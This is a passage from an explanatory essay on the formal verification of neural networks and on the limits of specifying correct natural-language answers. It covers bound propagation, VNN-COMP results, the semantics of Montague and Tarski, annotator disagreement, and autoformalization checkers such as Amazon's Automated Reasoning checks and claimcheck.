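This bound is below zero, so the proof fails, even though the property is true. For these inputs, neither ReLU changes the value it receives, so y is (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.3, which simplifies to 1.3 − 2·x2. Since x2 is at most 0.6, y is at least 0.1.

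The problem arises in step 3, which combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2. No input produces both, because the smallest h1 requires x1 to be 0.9 and the largest h2 requires it to be 1.1. Interval arithmetic is sound, because the true range always lies inside the calculated one, but it isn't complete. In a deep network, the calculated ranges can widen at each layer until they are useless.

### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

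Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. In the example, it records h1 as x1 − x2 instead of "between 0.3 and 0.7". Then x1 cancels out, and the lower bound is exactly 0.1.

Things get harder when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, because no single linear formula then describes the ReLU. The method puts it between two straight lines instead. Take a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1:

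`y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)`

We want to prove that y is always less than 0.6. Interval arithmetic shows only that y is at most 1. We can get a linear bound because ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, the straight line between its values at the two ends of the range, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below (x − 0.5)/2. So y is at most (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which is better but still not enough.

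Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately:

- If x is at most 0, both ReLUs give 0, so y is 0.
- If x is at least 0, ReLU(x) is simply x, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least x − 0.5. So y is at most 0.5.

Both results are below 0.6, which completes the proof. If one case had failed, the tool could have split it again or searched it for a counterexample.

The lower line had a slope of 1/2 before the split and 1 in the second case. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound, but some work much better than others. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for the best slopes and builds the assumptions of each case into its bounds. The choice of split also matters. Davis (2026) reports consistent speedups from examining a split's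 effects before choosing it.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Once a tool has fixed whether each ReLU is on or off, the network is a linear formula that is routine to check. A tool can therefore decide any property of this kind by splitting the problem into enough cases, and Rice's theorem does not prevent this. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ cases. Each network in the ACAS Xu benchmark advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision and has 300 neurons, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or more than 10⁹⁰.

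Good bounds rule out most cases in large groups, but nobody expects a method that always does this quickly, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a fast method for finding one whenever one exists would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, and decades of research have found none for those.

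A benchmark by Edoardo Manino, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, turns logic puzzles into networks. The four conditions from Philipp's miniature proof ("x or y", "x or not-y", "not-x or y" and "not-x or not-y") show how this can work. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and add up one ReLU for each condition:

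`P = ReLU(1 − x − y) + ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(x + y − 1)`

Each ReLU gives 1 if its condition fails and 0 if it is met, so P counts the failures. It is 1 for all four combinations of true and false. But the inputs to a network can also be fractions, and P is 0 when x and y are both 0.5. The network therefore needs a second output to exclude fractions:

`Q = x − ReLU(2x − 1) + y − ReLU(2y − 1)`

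For inputs between 0 and 1, Q is 0 only if x and y are both whole numbers. If a tool proves that P and Q are never both 0, the puzzle has no solution. The same construction works for puzzles with three variables in each condition, which are NP-complete. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would solve all of those puzzles fast.

As with Philipp's solvers, a counterexample is short, but a proof that none exists may have to list an enormous number of cases. The organizers of VNN-COMP hope to make tools supply such proofs eventually, but for now users usually have to trust the tool when it reports that a property is proved.

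### How large a network tools can verify

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. Kaulen and colleagues give these results for the same tool in 2025:

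| Network | Parameters | Allowed inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Each colour value changed by up to 1/255 of its range | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to an image | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | Changes to one pixel, several or all | 17 | 1 | 0 |

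The largest network, VGGNet16, was one of the easiest to verify. Some of its problems change only a single pixel, and the tools had far more time for each one than for each transformer problem. The transformer benchmark also excluded images that were easy to attack or verify. Transformers are still hard to bound, because they multiply values that both depend on the input. The ones in this benchmark have only two or three layers and label about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

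Language models are also transformers, but Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and three million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) concluded in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* that methods that analyse a model's parameters would not work well in practice at that scale. Three years later, the largest network in the competition is still VGGNet16, which has been included since 2022.

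Training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy. The 2026 competition included CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way. One of them, built to withstand changes of 2/255, labelled 83.54% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.04% were both correct and robust. For a similar network built to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%.

The tools also make mistakes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which two researchers created with Claude Code in two months, came second without a recorded error. Some errors may go unrecorded, however, because the organizers usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark avoids this problem by hiding counterexamples in its networks. In 2025, all 50 of its properties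 were false, yet the results list 12 of them as proved by NeuralSAT and 18 by another tool, CORA.

Rounding causes further trouble. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems of 2025, a tool called NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 properties were supposedly both true and false. Under the strictest scoring rule, NNV lost no points and came first. When the organizers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, they counted 19 of its proofs as errors and its score fell to zero. (For larger networks, NNV can use a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.)

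Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and ignore the rounding in a real network. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues specified a single software environment for judging counterexamples, which makes the verdicts reproducible. They acknowledge that borderline cases could still get different verdicts in other environments.

### Proofs about sets of sentences

Text has no colour values to adjust slightly, so researchers have to define a set of similar sentences in some other way. One option is to list permitted substitutes for each word. If 20 words in a film review have eight substitutes each, each of the 20 places can hold any of nine words, which allows 9²⁰, or about 12 quintillion, versions of the review.

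Language software represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each position in the review, a tool can compute the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the nine possible words, then pass the boxes through the network with interval arithmetic. If the resulting bounds show that the label is always "positive", this is proved for all 12 quintillion reviews. The boxes also contain points that don't belong to any word, which makes the bounds looser but still sound.

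The list of substitutes may be wrong, though. Programs often choose words with similar embeddings, but embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in many of the same contexts. Even real synonyms can fail in some contexts. "Cool" can replace "cold" in a weather report, but "a cool film" is praise and "a cold film" usually isn't. If the list allows this swap in a one-line review, a proof that the label can't change also proves that the network misclassifies one of the two reviews.

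Randomized smoothing runs the network many times on randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote. For a 100-word review, each run might show the network 10 words chosen at random and hide the rest. If someone replaces one word, only 10% of the possible selections include it, so at most 10% of the votes can change. A label with 75% of the votes would keep at least 65%. Replacing two words affects about 19% of the selections, so the label would still have a majority. Replacing three affects about 27%, so the label could lose its majority.

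So replacing any two words cannot change the result of the vote. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that covers about 12 trillion texts. There are too many selections to run them all, so the 75% is an estimate from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with high probability, such as 99.9%.

Smoothing doesn't use the network's internals, so it can work on a network of any size, given enough compute for the extra runs. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of black-box approach for language models. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's ordinary answers, and this version needs a fixed set of labels to vote on. The guarantee also covers word replacements that reverse the meaning, such as changing "not" to "now" in "This drug is not safe for children".

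The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP is meant to cover rewordings of whole sentences. One of its two data sets is about recognizing when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other is about medical questions. For each sentence, the benchmark's creators generated versions with altered letters or words, along with paraphrases by a language model. They converted the sentences into embeddings with Sentence-BERT and drew the smallest box around each group in a 30-dimensional space. The property to prove is that a small network gives the right label everywhere in the box. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this in 433 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 647.

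Each of the 647 counterexamples is a list of 30 numbers, which may not be the embedding of anything a person could write. They therefore don't show that the network mislabels 647 sentences. The proofs cover the rewordings that the creators used to draw the box, but anyone could have tested those one by one. How much the proofs add depends on how many other sentences fall inside the box, and there may be very few. A box that spans a tenth of the space in each of 30 dimensions fills 10⁻³⁰ of the space's volume. If a trillion sentences were scattered evenly through the space, the expected number in the box would be 10⁻¹⁸.

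Real sentences form clusters, so a box around a cluster should do much better than that. A larger box would contain more paraphrases, but also more sentences that mean something else. "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a robot engineer?" share most of their words, and their embeddings aren't guaranteed to be far apart. The proof also covers only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters. Sentence-BERT is far larger and is part of the trusted base. If it places a new paraphrase outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to that paraphrase.

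### Whether robust means right

Local robustness requires a network to give nearby images the same label, but that label can be wrong. A network that labels every image "frog" is locally robust everywhere, and this is trivial to prove. If a person has confirmed that an image labeled "frog" shows a frog, a proof of robustness around that image establishes that the label is also right for nearby images that still show a frog. The proof doesn't cover a new photograph of a frog, which will differ in nearly every pixel.

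Some specifications get closer to correctness. The ACAS Xu properties restrict the advice that a network may give in particular situations, although ruling out one bad manoeuvre doesn't show that the chosen one is best. Another benchmark includes networks that help a database find its records. A record's correct location is a matter of fact, so the specification can require every prediction in a given range to fall within a stated distance of that location, and a proof shows that the predictions are correct to within that distance. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the benchmark.

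A specification like this is much harder to write for generated content. One benchmark tests a network that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula can measure the distance in a picture, so a second network estimates it, and the property to prove is that the estimate is close to the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong about the distance in the picture.

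Dolcetti and colleagues point out that properties of generative models are harder to identify and formalize than those of classifiers. For a language model, the precondition would have to include every way of asking a question, and the postcondition would have to accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Researchers could use a second model to judge the answers, as in the road-scene benchmark, but the proof would then rely on that model's judgments, including its mistakes. A faster verifier, even one that could handle all 235 billion parameters of Qwen3, would still need a formal specification of which answers are right.

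## Whether a correct answer in natural language can be specified

Suppose someone asks an assistant to "make this poem better". Two good editors may agree that a word is misspelt but still prefer different revisions, and neither has a rule that the other must accept. Nobody can write a specification for this request because people don't agree on what makes a poem better.

Suppose three friends ask the assistant to split a £90 restaurant bill fairly. They ordered food worth £50, £25 and £15. They could pay £30 each, or each could pay for their own food. Both rules are exact and easy to calculate, but the friend who ordered least would pay £30 under the first and £15 under the second. People use "fairly" to mean either, so the friends have to choose a rule before a program can check the assistant's answer.

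An answer to "Where did I leave my keys?" is right if the keys are there. This criterion is exact and undisputed, and anyone in the house can check the answer by looking, but a program that has only the text of the conversation can't. A camera might let the program check, and a vote might settle a dispute over a bill, but neither would define what makes one poem better than another.

Requests that look simpler than these can fail too, often because of how ordinary language works.

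### Ambiguity and vagueness

A security company reports, "Every guard watched a door." This could mean that each guard watched some door, perhaps a different one, or that there was a single door that all of them watched. Logic has a separate formula for each reading, with ∀ for "for all" and ∃ for "there is":

```
separate doors:  ∀x (guard(x) → ∃y (door(y) ∧ watched(x, y)))
single door:     ∃y (door(y) ∧ ∀x (guard(x) → watched(x, y)))
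```

If each of a museum's three guards watched a different door, the separate-doors formula is true and the single-door formula is false. Both formulas are exact, and a program could test either one against a record of who stood where, but the sentence alone doesn't determine which one to test. The writer can usually say which one they meant, if asked.

Asking the writer what they meant helps less when a word is vague, because the writer may not have had an exact meaning in mind. The standard example is an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. It has two premises, that a pile of 10,000 grains is a heap and that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second premise 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. A proof assistant would accept the argument, because each step follows from the last. The mistake must therefore be in the premises,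 though both sound true.

A programmer could define a heap as at least 500 grains. A program can check that definition, but the definition isn't what people mean by the word, since nobody thinks the 500th grain makes the difference. "Write a brief reply" has the same problem. Most people would accept 40 words and complain about 1,000, but there is no exact length at which a reply stops being brief.

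### Cases nobody foresaw

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out in 1945 that even if people agree on how to use a word today, they may later meet a case where they don't know whether it applies. People agree about which animals are cats, but they wouldn't know whether to call an animal a cat if it grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after it died. Waismann called this open texture. A more exact definition can reduce vagueness, but no definition covers every case that might arise.

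H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, applied the idea to law. In 1958 he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller replied with the case of a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. A council today would also have to decide whether the rule covers delivery robots.

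A judge can ask what the ban is for. If its purpose is to protect people from traffic, the truck on its pedestal is harmless, but a fast delivery robot may be dangerous. The council could define a vehicle as any motorized object weighing more than 20 kg, which a program could apply, but that definition would also ban electric wheelchairs. The council would presumably add an exception after a complaint, and the new definition would have other gaps.

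This is less of a problem for software specifications, because the programmer decides what the inputs can be. A sorting routine for whole numbers will never receive anything that might or might not be a whole number. An assistant's inputs aren't restricted in this way. For example, a user who tells it to delete every email from recruiters may have forgotten that one of those emails contains a signed contract.

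### True statements that mislead

A head teacher asks an assistant about the exam results, and it replies, "Some students passed," when in fact all of them did. The usual translation of this reply into logic is ∃x (student(x) ∧ passed(x)), which is true if at least one student passed. A checker that uses this formula will accept the reply, but the head teacher will conclude that somebody failed.

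In lectures in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice explained why "some" suggests "not all". Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation needs, and a speaker who knew that everyone had passed would normally say so. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature. It isn't part of the literal meaning, because the speaker can take it back without contradiction: "Some students passed. In fact, they all did."

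A stricter checker could reject "some" whenever "all" is true. But if the assistant has seen only half of the results, "some" is the most it can responsibly claim. If the head teacher asked only because the course will close unless somebody passes, "Yes, some students passed" isn't misleading either. The checker would need information about what the assistant had seen and why the head teacher asked in order to determine whether the reply is misleading.

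### Many good answers, and facts about the world

A question can have several right answers and still be easy to check, as with the factors of 8051. The trouble starts when nobody can state what all the good answers have in common. There may be hundreds of good names for a new bakery. A program can check that a name is short and that no other bakery in town uses it, but a terrible name can pass both tests. Comparing the name with a list of approved ones would reject any good name that the list's author hadn't thought of. (Developers often use a judge model for this, which makes mistakes of its own.)

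Other answers are true or false, but axioms cannot settle them. One example is "The pharmacy on Mill Street closes at nine." A proof assistant can derive this from the premise that the pharmacy's website is up to date, but then the website becomes part of the trusted base. If the pharmacist changed the hours this morning and forgot to update the website, every repetition of the check will give the same wrong verdict. Unlike a theorem, the sentence may also be true on Tuesday and false on Sunday.

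### Montague's case for a formal English

Some logicians deny that natural language differs in kind from logic. Montague (1970), in *Universal grammar*, held that there is "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians". In a 1964 textbook, quoted in *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language* (Caponigro, 2026), he and a colleague had called the systematic study of the logic of ordinary English "either extremely laborious or impossible". He changed his mind after teaching a seminar on the philosophy of language in Amsterdam in 1966, and began to work out formal rules for parts of English.

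Montague's method relies on the principle of compositionality, which is that the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how the grammar combines them. A modernized example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) shows how this works. With a guard in place of the original's man, the translation of "Every guard is singing" goes like this:

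```
every                    λP λQ ∀x [P(x) → Q(x)]
every guard              λQ ∀x [guard(x) → Q(x)]
every guard is singing   ∀x [guard(x) → singing(x)]
```

The symbol λ marks a gap for another expression to fill. The word "every" has two gaps, P and Q, and the resulting sentence is true if everything with property P also has property Q. "Guard" fills P, and "is singing" fills Q. The last line means that anything that is a guard is singing.

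Nobody has to interpret the sentence during the translation, and the same entry for "every" works in any other sentence of this kind. A short list of words and rules therefore covers an unlimited number of sentences. The translations also support proofs. A proof checker can confirm from the last line and "Ada is a guard" that Ada is singing.

Montague can also account for the ambiguous report about the doors, because his rules can build that sentence in two ways. Combining "every guard" with "watched a door" gives the separate-doors formula. Starting from "every guard watched it", where "it" is a placeholder, and replacing "it" with "a door" at the end gives the single-door formula. So a formal theory can state exactly which readings a sentence has, and ambiguity alone doesn't show that English is beyond formal treatment.

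The theory does not determine which of the readings is intended. In "Universal grammar", a sentence that has more than one analysis is true or false only relative to one of them. To account for context, Montague also made meaning depend on a possible state of the world and on the occasion of use. If Jones tells Smith "I am hungry", for example, it follows that Smith could truly reply "thou art hungry". The rules are enough to derive this once the speaker and the listener are named. But "every guard" in the company's report presumably means every guard on duty that night, not every guard on Earth, and a person or another program has to supply that restriction.

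The largest gap is in the vocabulary. In the formula, "guard" and "singing" are names for sets, and the derivation does not determine whether a man who hums is singing or whether a volunteer at the door is a guard. Montague could add rules about particular words, which he called meaning postulates. "John finds a unicorn" implies that there is a unicorn, while "John seeks a unicorn" need not, and in his system a postulate about "find" accounts for part of the difference. Somebody has to write such rules word by word, and Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park suggests that the rules for "vehicle" would never be complete.

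Montague was probably right about grammar, but formal and natural languages differ in their definitions, and that difference matters for checking. In Lean's mathematical library, the definition of the zeta function can be traced step by step to the basic rules of the logic. The English word "guard" has no such definition, and writing it inside a formula doesn't give it one. Montague conceded that nobody had yet produced an adequate and comprehensive theory of meaning, and he deliberately kept his fragment of English small.

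### Tarski's doubts and a logic for vague words

Alfred Tarski, who had supervised Montague's studies at Berkeley, was more doubtful about everyday language. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, required a definition of truth to imply a statement of this form for every sentence of a language: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This gives the condition under which the sentence is true, but someone must still observe snow to find out whether the condition is met.

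Tarski thought that truth could be rigorously defined only for a language with an exactly specified structure, including its vocabulary, axioms and rules of proof. No spoken language has such a structure. In his view, the best option is to replace part of the language with an exact substitute that differs from it "as little as possible". The quotation marks are his, and he gave no way to measure the difference. Anyone who formalizes an English sentence faces the same problem, because they have to judge whether an exact formula is faithful to a sentence whose meaning isn't exactly specified.

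Tarski's other worry was the liar paradox. If "This sentence is not true" is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. He traced the contradiction to languages that can refer to their own sentences and call them true, as English can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains that his solution was to define truth for one language in a second, stronger language. The paradox rules out a complete and consistent definition of truth for English within English, but it hardly affects ordinary requests, such as questions about train times, because they don't involve sentences that deny their own truth.

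Vagueness affects far more requests, and logicians have a partial remedy called supervaluation, which Bas van Fraassen developed in the 1960s and Kit Fine applied to vague words in 1975. Suppose reasonable people would set the upper limit for a "brief" reply anywhere between 50 and 150 words. Under supervaluation, a statement is true if it is true for every limit in that range, false if it is false for every limit, and otherwise neither. A 40-word reply is therefore brief, a 300-word reply is not, and the claim that a 100-word reply is brief is neither true nor false.

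Most of ordinary logic still holds. "This 100-word reply is either brief or not brief" is true, because it is true wherever the limit for "brief" is set. Every exact definition of a heap has a point where removing one grain makes the difference, so the premise that one grain never matters is false and the heap argument fails. But it also follows that some number of grains makes a heap while one fewer doesn't, even though this isn't true of any particular number. Many philosophers find that consequence hard to accept.

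A program can use this method to accept clear cases, reject clear failures and report the rest as undecided. But the limits of 50 and 150 words are as arbitrary as the single cutoff was, since a reply of 151 words isn't obviously too long. A developer can widen the range to reduce disputed verdicts, though this leaves more replies undecided.

### Whether disagreement between readers is a mistake

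Most sentences may have one right reading in context, with disagreements arising only from carelessness. Researchers have tested this with a task called natural language inference. Annotators read a premise and a hypothesis, then label the pair by whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Proof checkers perform a similar check on formulas.

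The ChaosNLI data set has 100 judgments for each pair of sentences. In an example from Choi (2026), *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, the premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful." Of the 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. The 25 who chose entailment may have taken "can be" to imply that some offices aren't helpful, which would be an implicature of the kind Grice described.

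Choi also tested whether logical words such as "not", "every" and "most" account for the disagreement. Across 3,113 pairs, a model with 20 measures of such words explained only about 5% of the variation in how much people disagreed. Montague's method handles these words best, so even a perfect treatment of them would probably leave most of the disagreement. The program that identified the words made some errors. ChaosNLI also contains only pairs on which earlier annotators had split three to two, so the figures don't show how often people disagree about ordinary sentences.

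Asking the same people again can help separate carelessness from a real difference in reading. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) illustrates this with the remark "You're being ridiculous." If one person calls it offensive both times and another calls it inoffensive both times, they probably have different standards. A person who changes their answer may have been tired the first time.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it.

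Some of the disagreement clearly came from annotators' mistakes. One premise stated that the price of a newspaper preprint "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had chosen entailment and another contradiction, but both later rejected their own explanations. The two who had chosen neutral, because the premise gives no maximum price, stood by theirs. Counting each label once per pair, everyone who had chosen the label later withdrew their support for it in 129 of 878 cases.

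But the annotators upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 88.57%. The average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50 when they withdrew their own mistakes, and to 1.28 when the other three annotators decided instead. If every pair needs at least one label, then roughly a third of the extra labels were errors by the annotators' own judgment, and nearly two thirds were by their peers' judgment. The remaining extra labels seem to reflect real differences. This estimate depends on who judges the mistakes, and people may be too lenient toward explanations they recognize as their own.

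People may also disagree because the text leaves out information. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 225 pairs in which the premise was the caption of a photograph. Five people judged each pair with the caption and later with the photograph. If missing information were the only cause, the photographs should have reduced disagreement. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs but rose for 85, and the average hardly changed. A photograph resolves some ambiguities but introduces others, such as what someone's facial expression means.

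The annotators were also fairly confident. With captions, their average confidence was 5.39 out of 6 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. This suggests that they weren't mostly guessing, though it doesn't prove that their readings were reasonable.

Some of the difference in labels comes more from the annotators than from the sentences. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that some annotators in the data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues used certain labels more often than others did. They may have had different standards for when one sentence "follows" from another. Training could probably make their labels more similar, though mainly by teaching them all to apply the same convention.

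So the disagreement is partly noise, and a second look removes much of it. But a specification that allows only one label per pair would still count some readings as errors even though careful people defend them a month later.

### Restricting the language

A practical response is to ask people to write in a part of English that is already exact, rather than try to formalize the whole language. Attempto Controlled English, developed at the University of Zurich, looks like ordinary English, but its rules allow only one translation of each sentence into logic. "Every guard watches a door" always means that each guard watches some door, not necessarily the same one. A writer who means a single door has to write "There is a door that every guard watches."

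The aerospace industry writes maintenance manuals in a looser version, Simplified Technical English, which gives most approved words a single meaning. "Follow", for instance, can mean only "come after", so writers have to tell mechanics to "obey" the safety instructions.

These languages remove much of the ambiguity, but they don't define "guard" any better than Montague did. Writers also have to learn them, and most people who use an assistant won't. A program could translate ordinary requests into controlled English, but it might change their meaning. The user could at least read the translation before the assistant acts on it, which is harder with a logical formula.

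Lawyers and programmers have gone further with some statutes. In 2021 Denis Merigoux and colleagues presented Catala, a programming language for laws that amount to calculations. The code for each article sits next to the article's text so a lawyer and a programmer can check them together. The language also has a built-in way to write a general rule followed by its exceptions. When the team translated the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official program.

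Merigoux and colleagues also translated a section of US tax law. It lets a single person who sells a home keep up to $250,000 of the profit tax-free if they owned it and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. The calculation is exact, and a program can do it faster and more reliably than a tax official. But the program can't determine when the house was the seller's principal residence, so someone has to enter that on a form. If the seller divided each year between two houses, officials consider such things as where the family lives and where the bills go.

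Legislators could get rid of the box by defining a principal residence as one where the owner spends at least 183 nights a year. With reliable records, a program could then decide every case. An owner who spent 170 nights at home and the rest of the year in hospital would fail the test, though an official with some discretion would probably let them pass. Hart saw this drawback in any rule that leaves nothing to judgment, because whoever writes it has to decide cases before knowing what they will be like. The drawback may be acceptable for a benefit that millions of people claim and a computer has to calculate. A family that asks an assistant to help care for an elderly parent can't list the cases in advance, and would lose most of what it wanted if it had to.

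## Translating natural language into formal statements

Few companies will rewrite their policies in controlled English or a programming language like Catala, but they can have a language model translate the ordinary text into logic. Researchers call this translation autoformalization. A solver or proof assistant then checks the formulas, and the system reports the result as a verdict on the text. Amazon sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that want to check what their chatbots tell people. An, Bayless and colleagues use a park's admission fees as an example to explain it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

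### From a park's fees to a verdict

Slightly shortened, the park's policy is:

- Regular admission costs $50. In the low season it costs 75% of that.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 and come in fives. Anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off.
- A federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense.

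A senior who wants to visit in the low season asks whether $35.40 is enough, and the chatbot says no. The service checks this answer in four steps:

1. A language model translates the policy into rules. The low-season rule becomes `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`, which means "if it is the low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee". The company can review and correct the rules.
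2. Several language models translate the conversation into premises (the visitor is a senior, it is the low season, the visitor has $35.40) and a conclusion (the visitor can't enter).
3. A solver searches for a case in which the rules and premises are true but the conclusion is false.
4. The service reports "valid" if no such case exists. Here the solver finds one, along with another case in which the visitor really can't enter. The service therefore reports that the chatbot's answer is compatible with the policy but doesn't follow from it.

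From step 3 on, the result is guaranteed to follow logically from the formulas, but the formulas are a language model's prediction of what the text means.

The chatbot's answer leaves out the credits. Without them, the senior discount reduces the low-season fee from $37.50 to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75. With 15 credits, the discount is 25%, so the fee is about $38.13 before tax. But the visitor pays $9 for the credits, which cover $15 of the fee, and pays the remaining $23.13 in cash. The total is $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, six cents under budget. An and colleagues report that two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly classified the chatbot's answer as valid.

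However, the solver would have proved the chatbot right if the translation had left out the credits, or if "final expense" meant something else. An and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.13 that the visitor spends. If the park taxes the full fee of $38.13 instead, the tax is $3.81 and the total is $35.94, which the visitor can't afford.

The solver makes no mistake in any of these cases. It receives only the formulas and cannot check them against the original text, so a better solver would return the same result faster.

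*VeriCoT (2025)* applies a similar design to a language model's own reasoning, translating each step into logic. If a step needs a term that the system doesn't have, a language model adds one and tries again, up to three times. If the translation still fails, the system marks the step as untranslatable. This catches steps that the model can't translate, but not steps that it translates into a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning.

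### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues claim that Amazon's service is more than 99% sound. They measure soundness as the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. More than one in 100 of the service's approvals could therefore still be wrong.

The service was tested on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of questions and answers about policies. In the strictest setting, three language models had to agree on the translation. The service wrongly approved an answer in 10 of 1,689 decisions, so 99.4% of its decisions avoided this error. But it approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong.

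| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 169 of 1,131 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 of 1,131 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three judge models must agree, no logic | 366 of 1,131 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |

The strictest setting approved less than half as many right answers as the judge models did. Its approvals were somewhat more reliable, but there were so few errors that the difference could be chance. It failed to approve 85% of the right answers, which a company would have to send to a person or ask the chatbot to try again. That may be acceptable for a bank, but most people wouldn't expect it from "99%".

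Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but three models can all omit the credits. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, tested translations of FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in English. Their best model produced a formula equivalent to the reference on its first attempt for 44.1% of the items, and within ten attempts for 55.2%. Another model, Qwen3-14B, scored 42.7% with either one attempt or ten, so the extra attempts corrected none of its wrong translations.

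### Translating the formula back

Another way to catch a bad translation is to show a language model the text and the formula and ask whether they match. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *claimcheck* that reading the text biases the model's judgment. A model that has just read "sort a list" is biased toward finding a description of sorting in the specification. Their tool, also called claimcheck, uses two models. The first receives only the formal statement and describes it in English. The second compares this description with the original request, without access to the formal statement.

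In one test, the request is to remove the front element from an array `a` and return the result, `c`. The Dafny contract requires `a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`. That range stops before the last element, so the contract describes a program that removes the last element instead of the first. The first model wrote that `c` contains everything except the last element, and the second detected that this didn't match the request.

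Amster and colleagues built a test set of 3,234 pairs of English and formal statements in four formal languages. The Dafny pairs come from textbook programs, and the Lean, Isabelle and Rocq pairs come from university mathematics competitions. To create unfaithful pairs, they changed the meaning of either the English or the formal statement. They also rewrote many formal statements without changing the meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits. All 182 unfaithful Dafny pairs still passed verification.

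Each score below is the average of two percentages, the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

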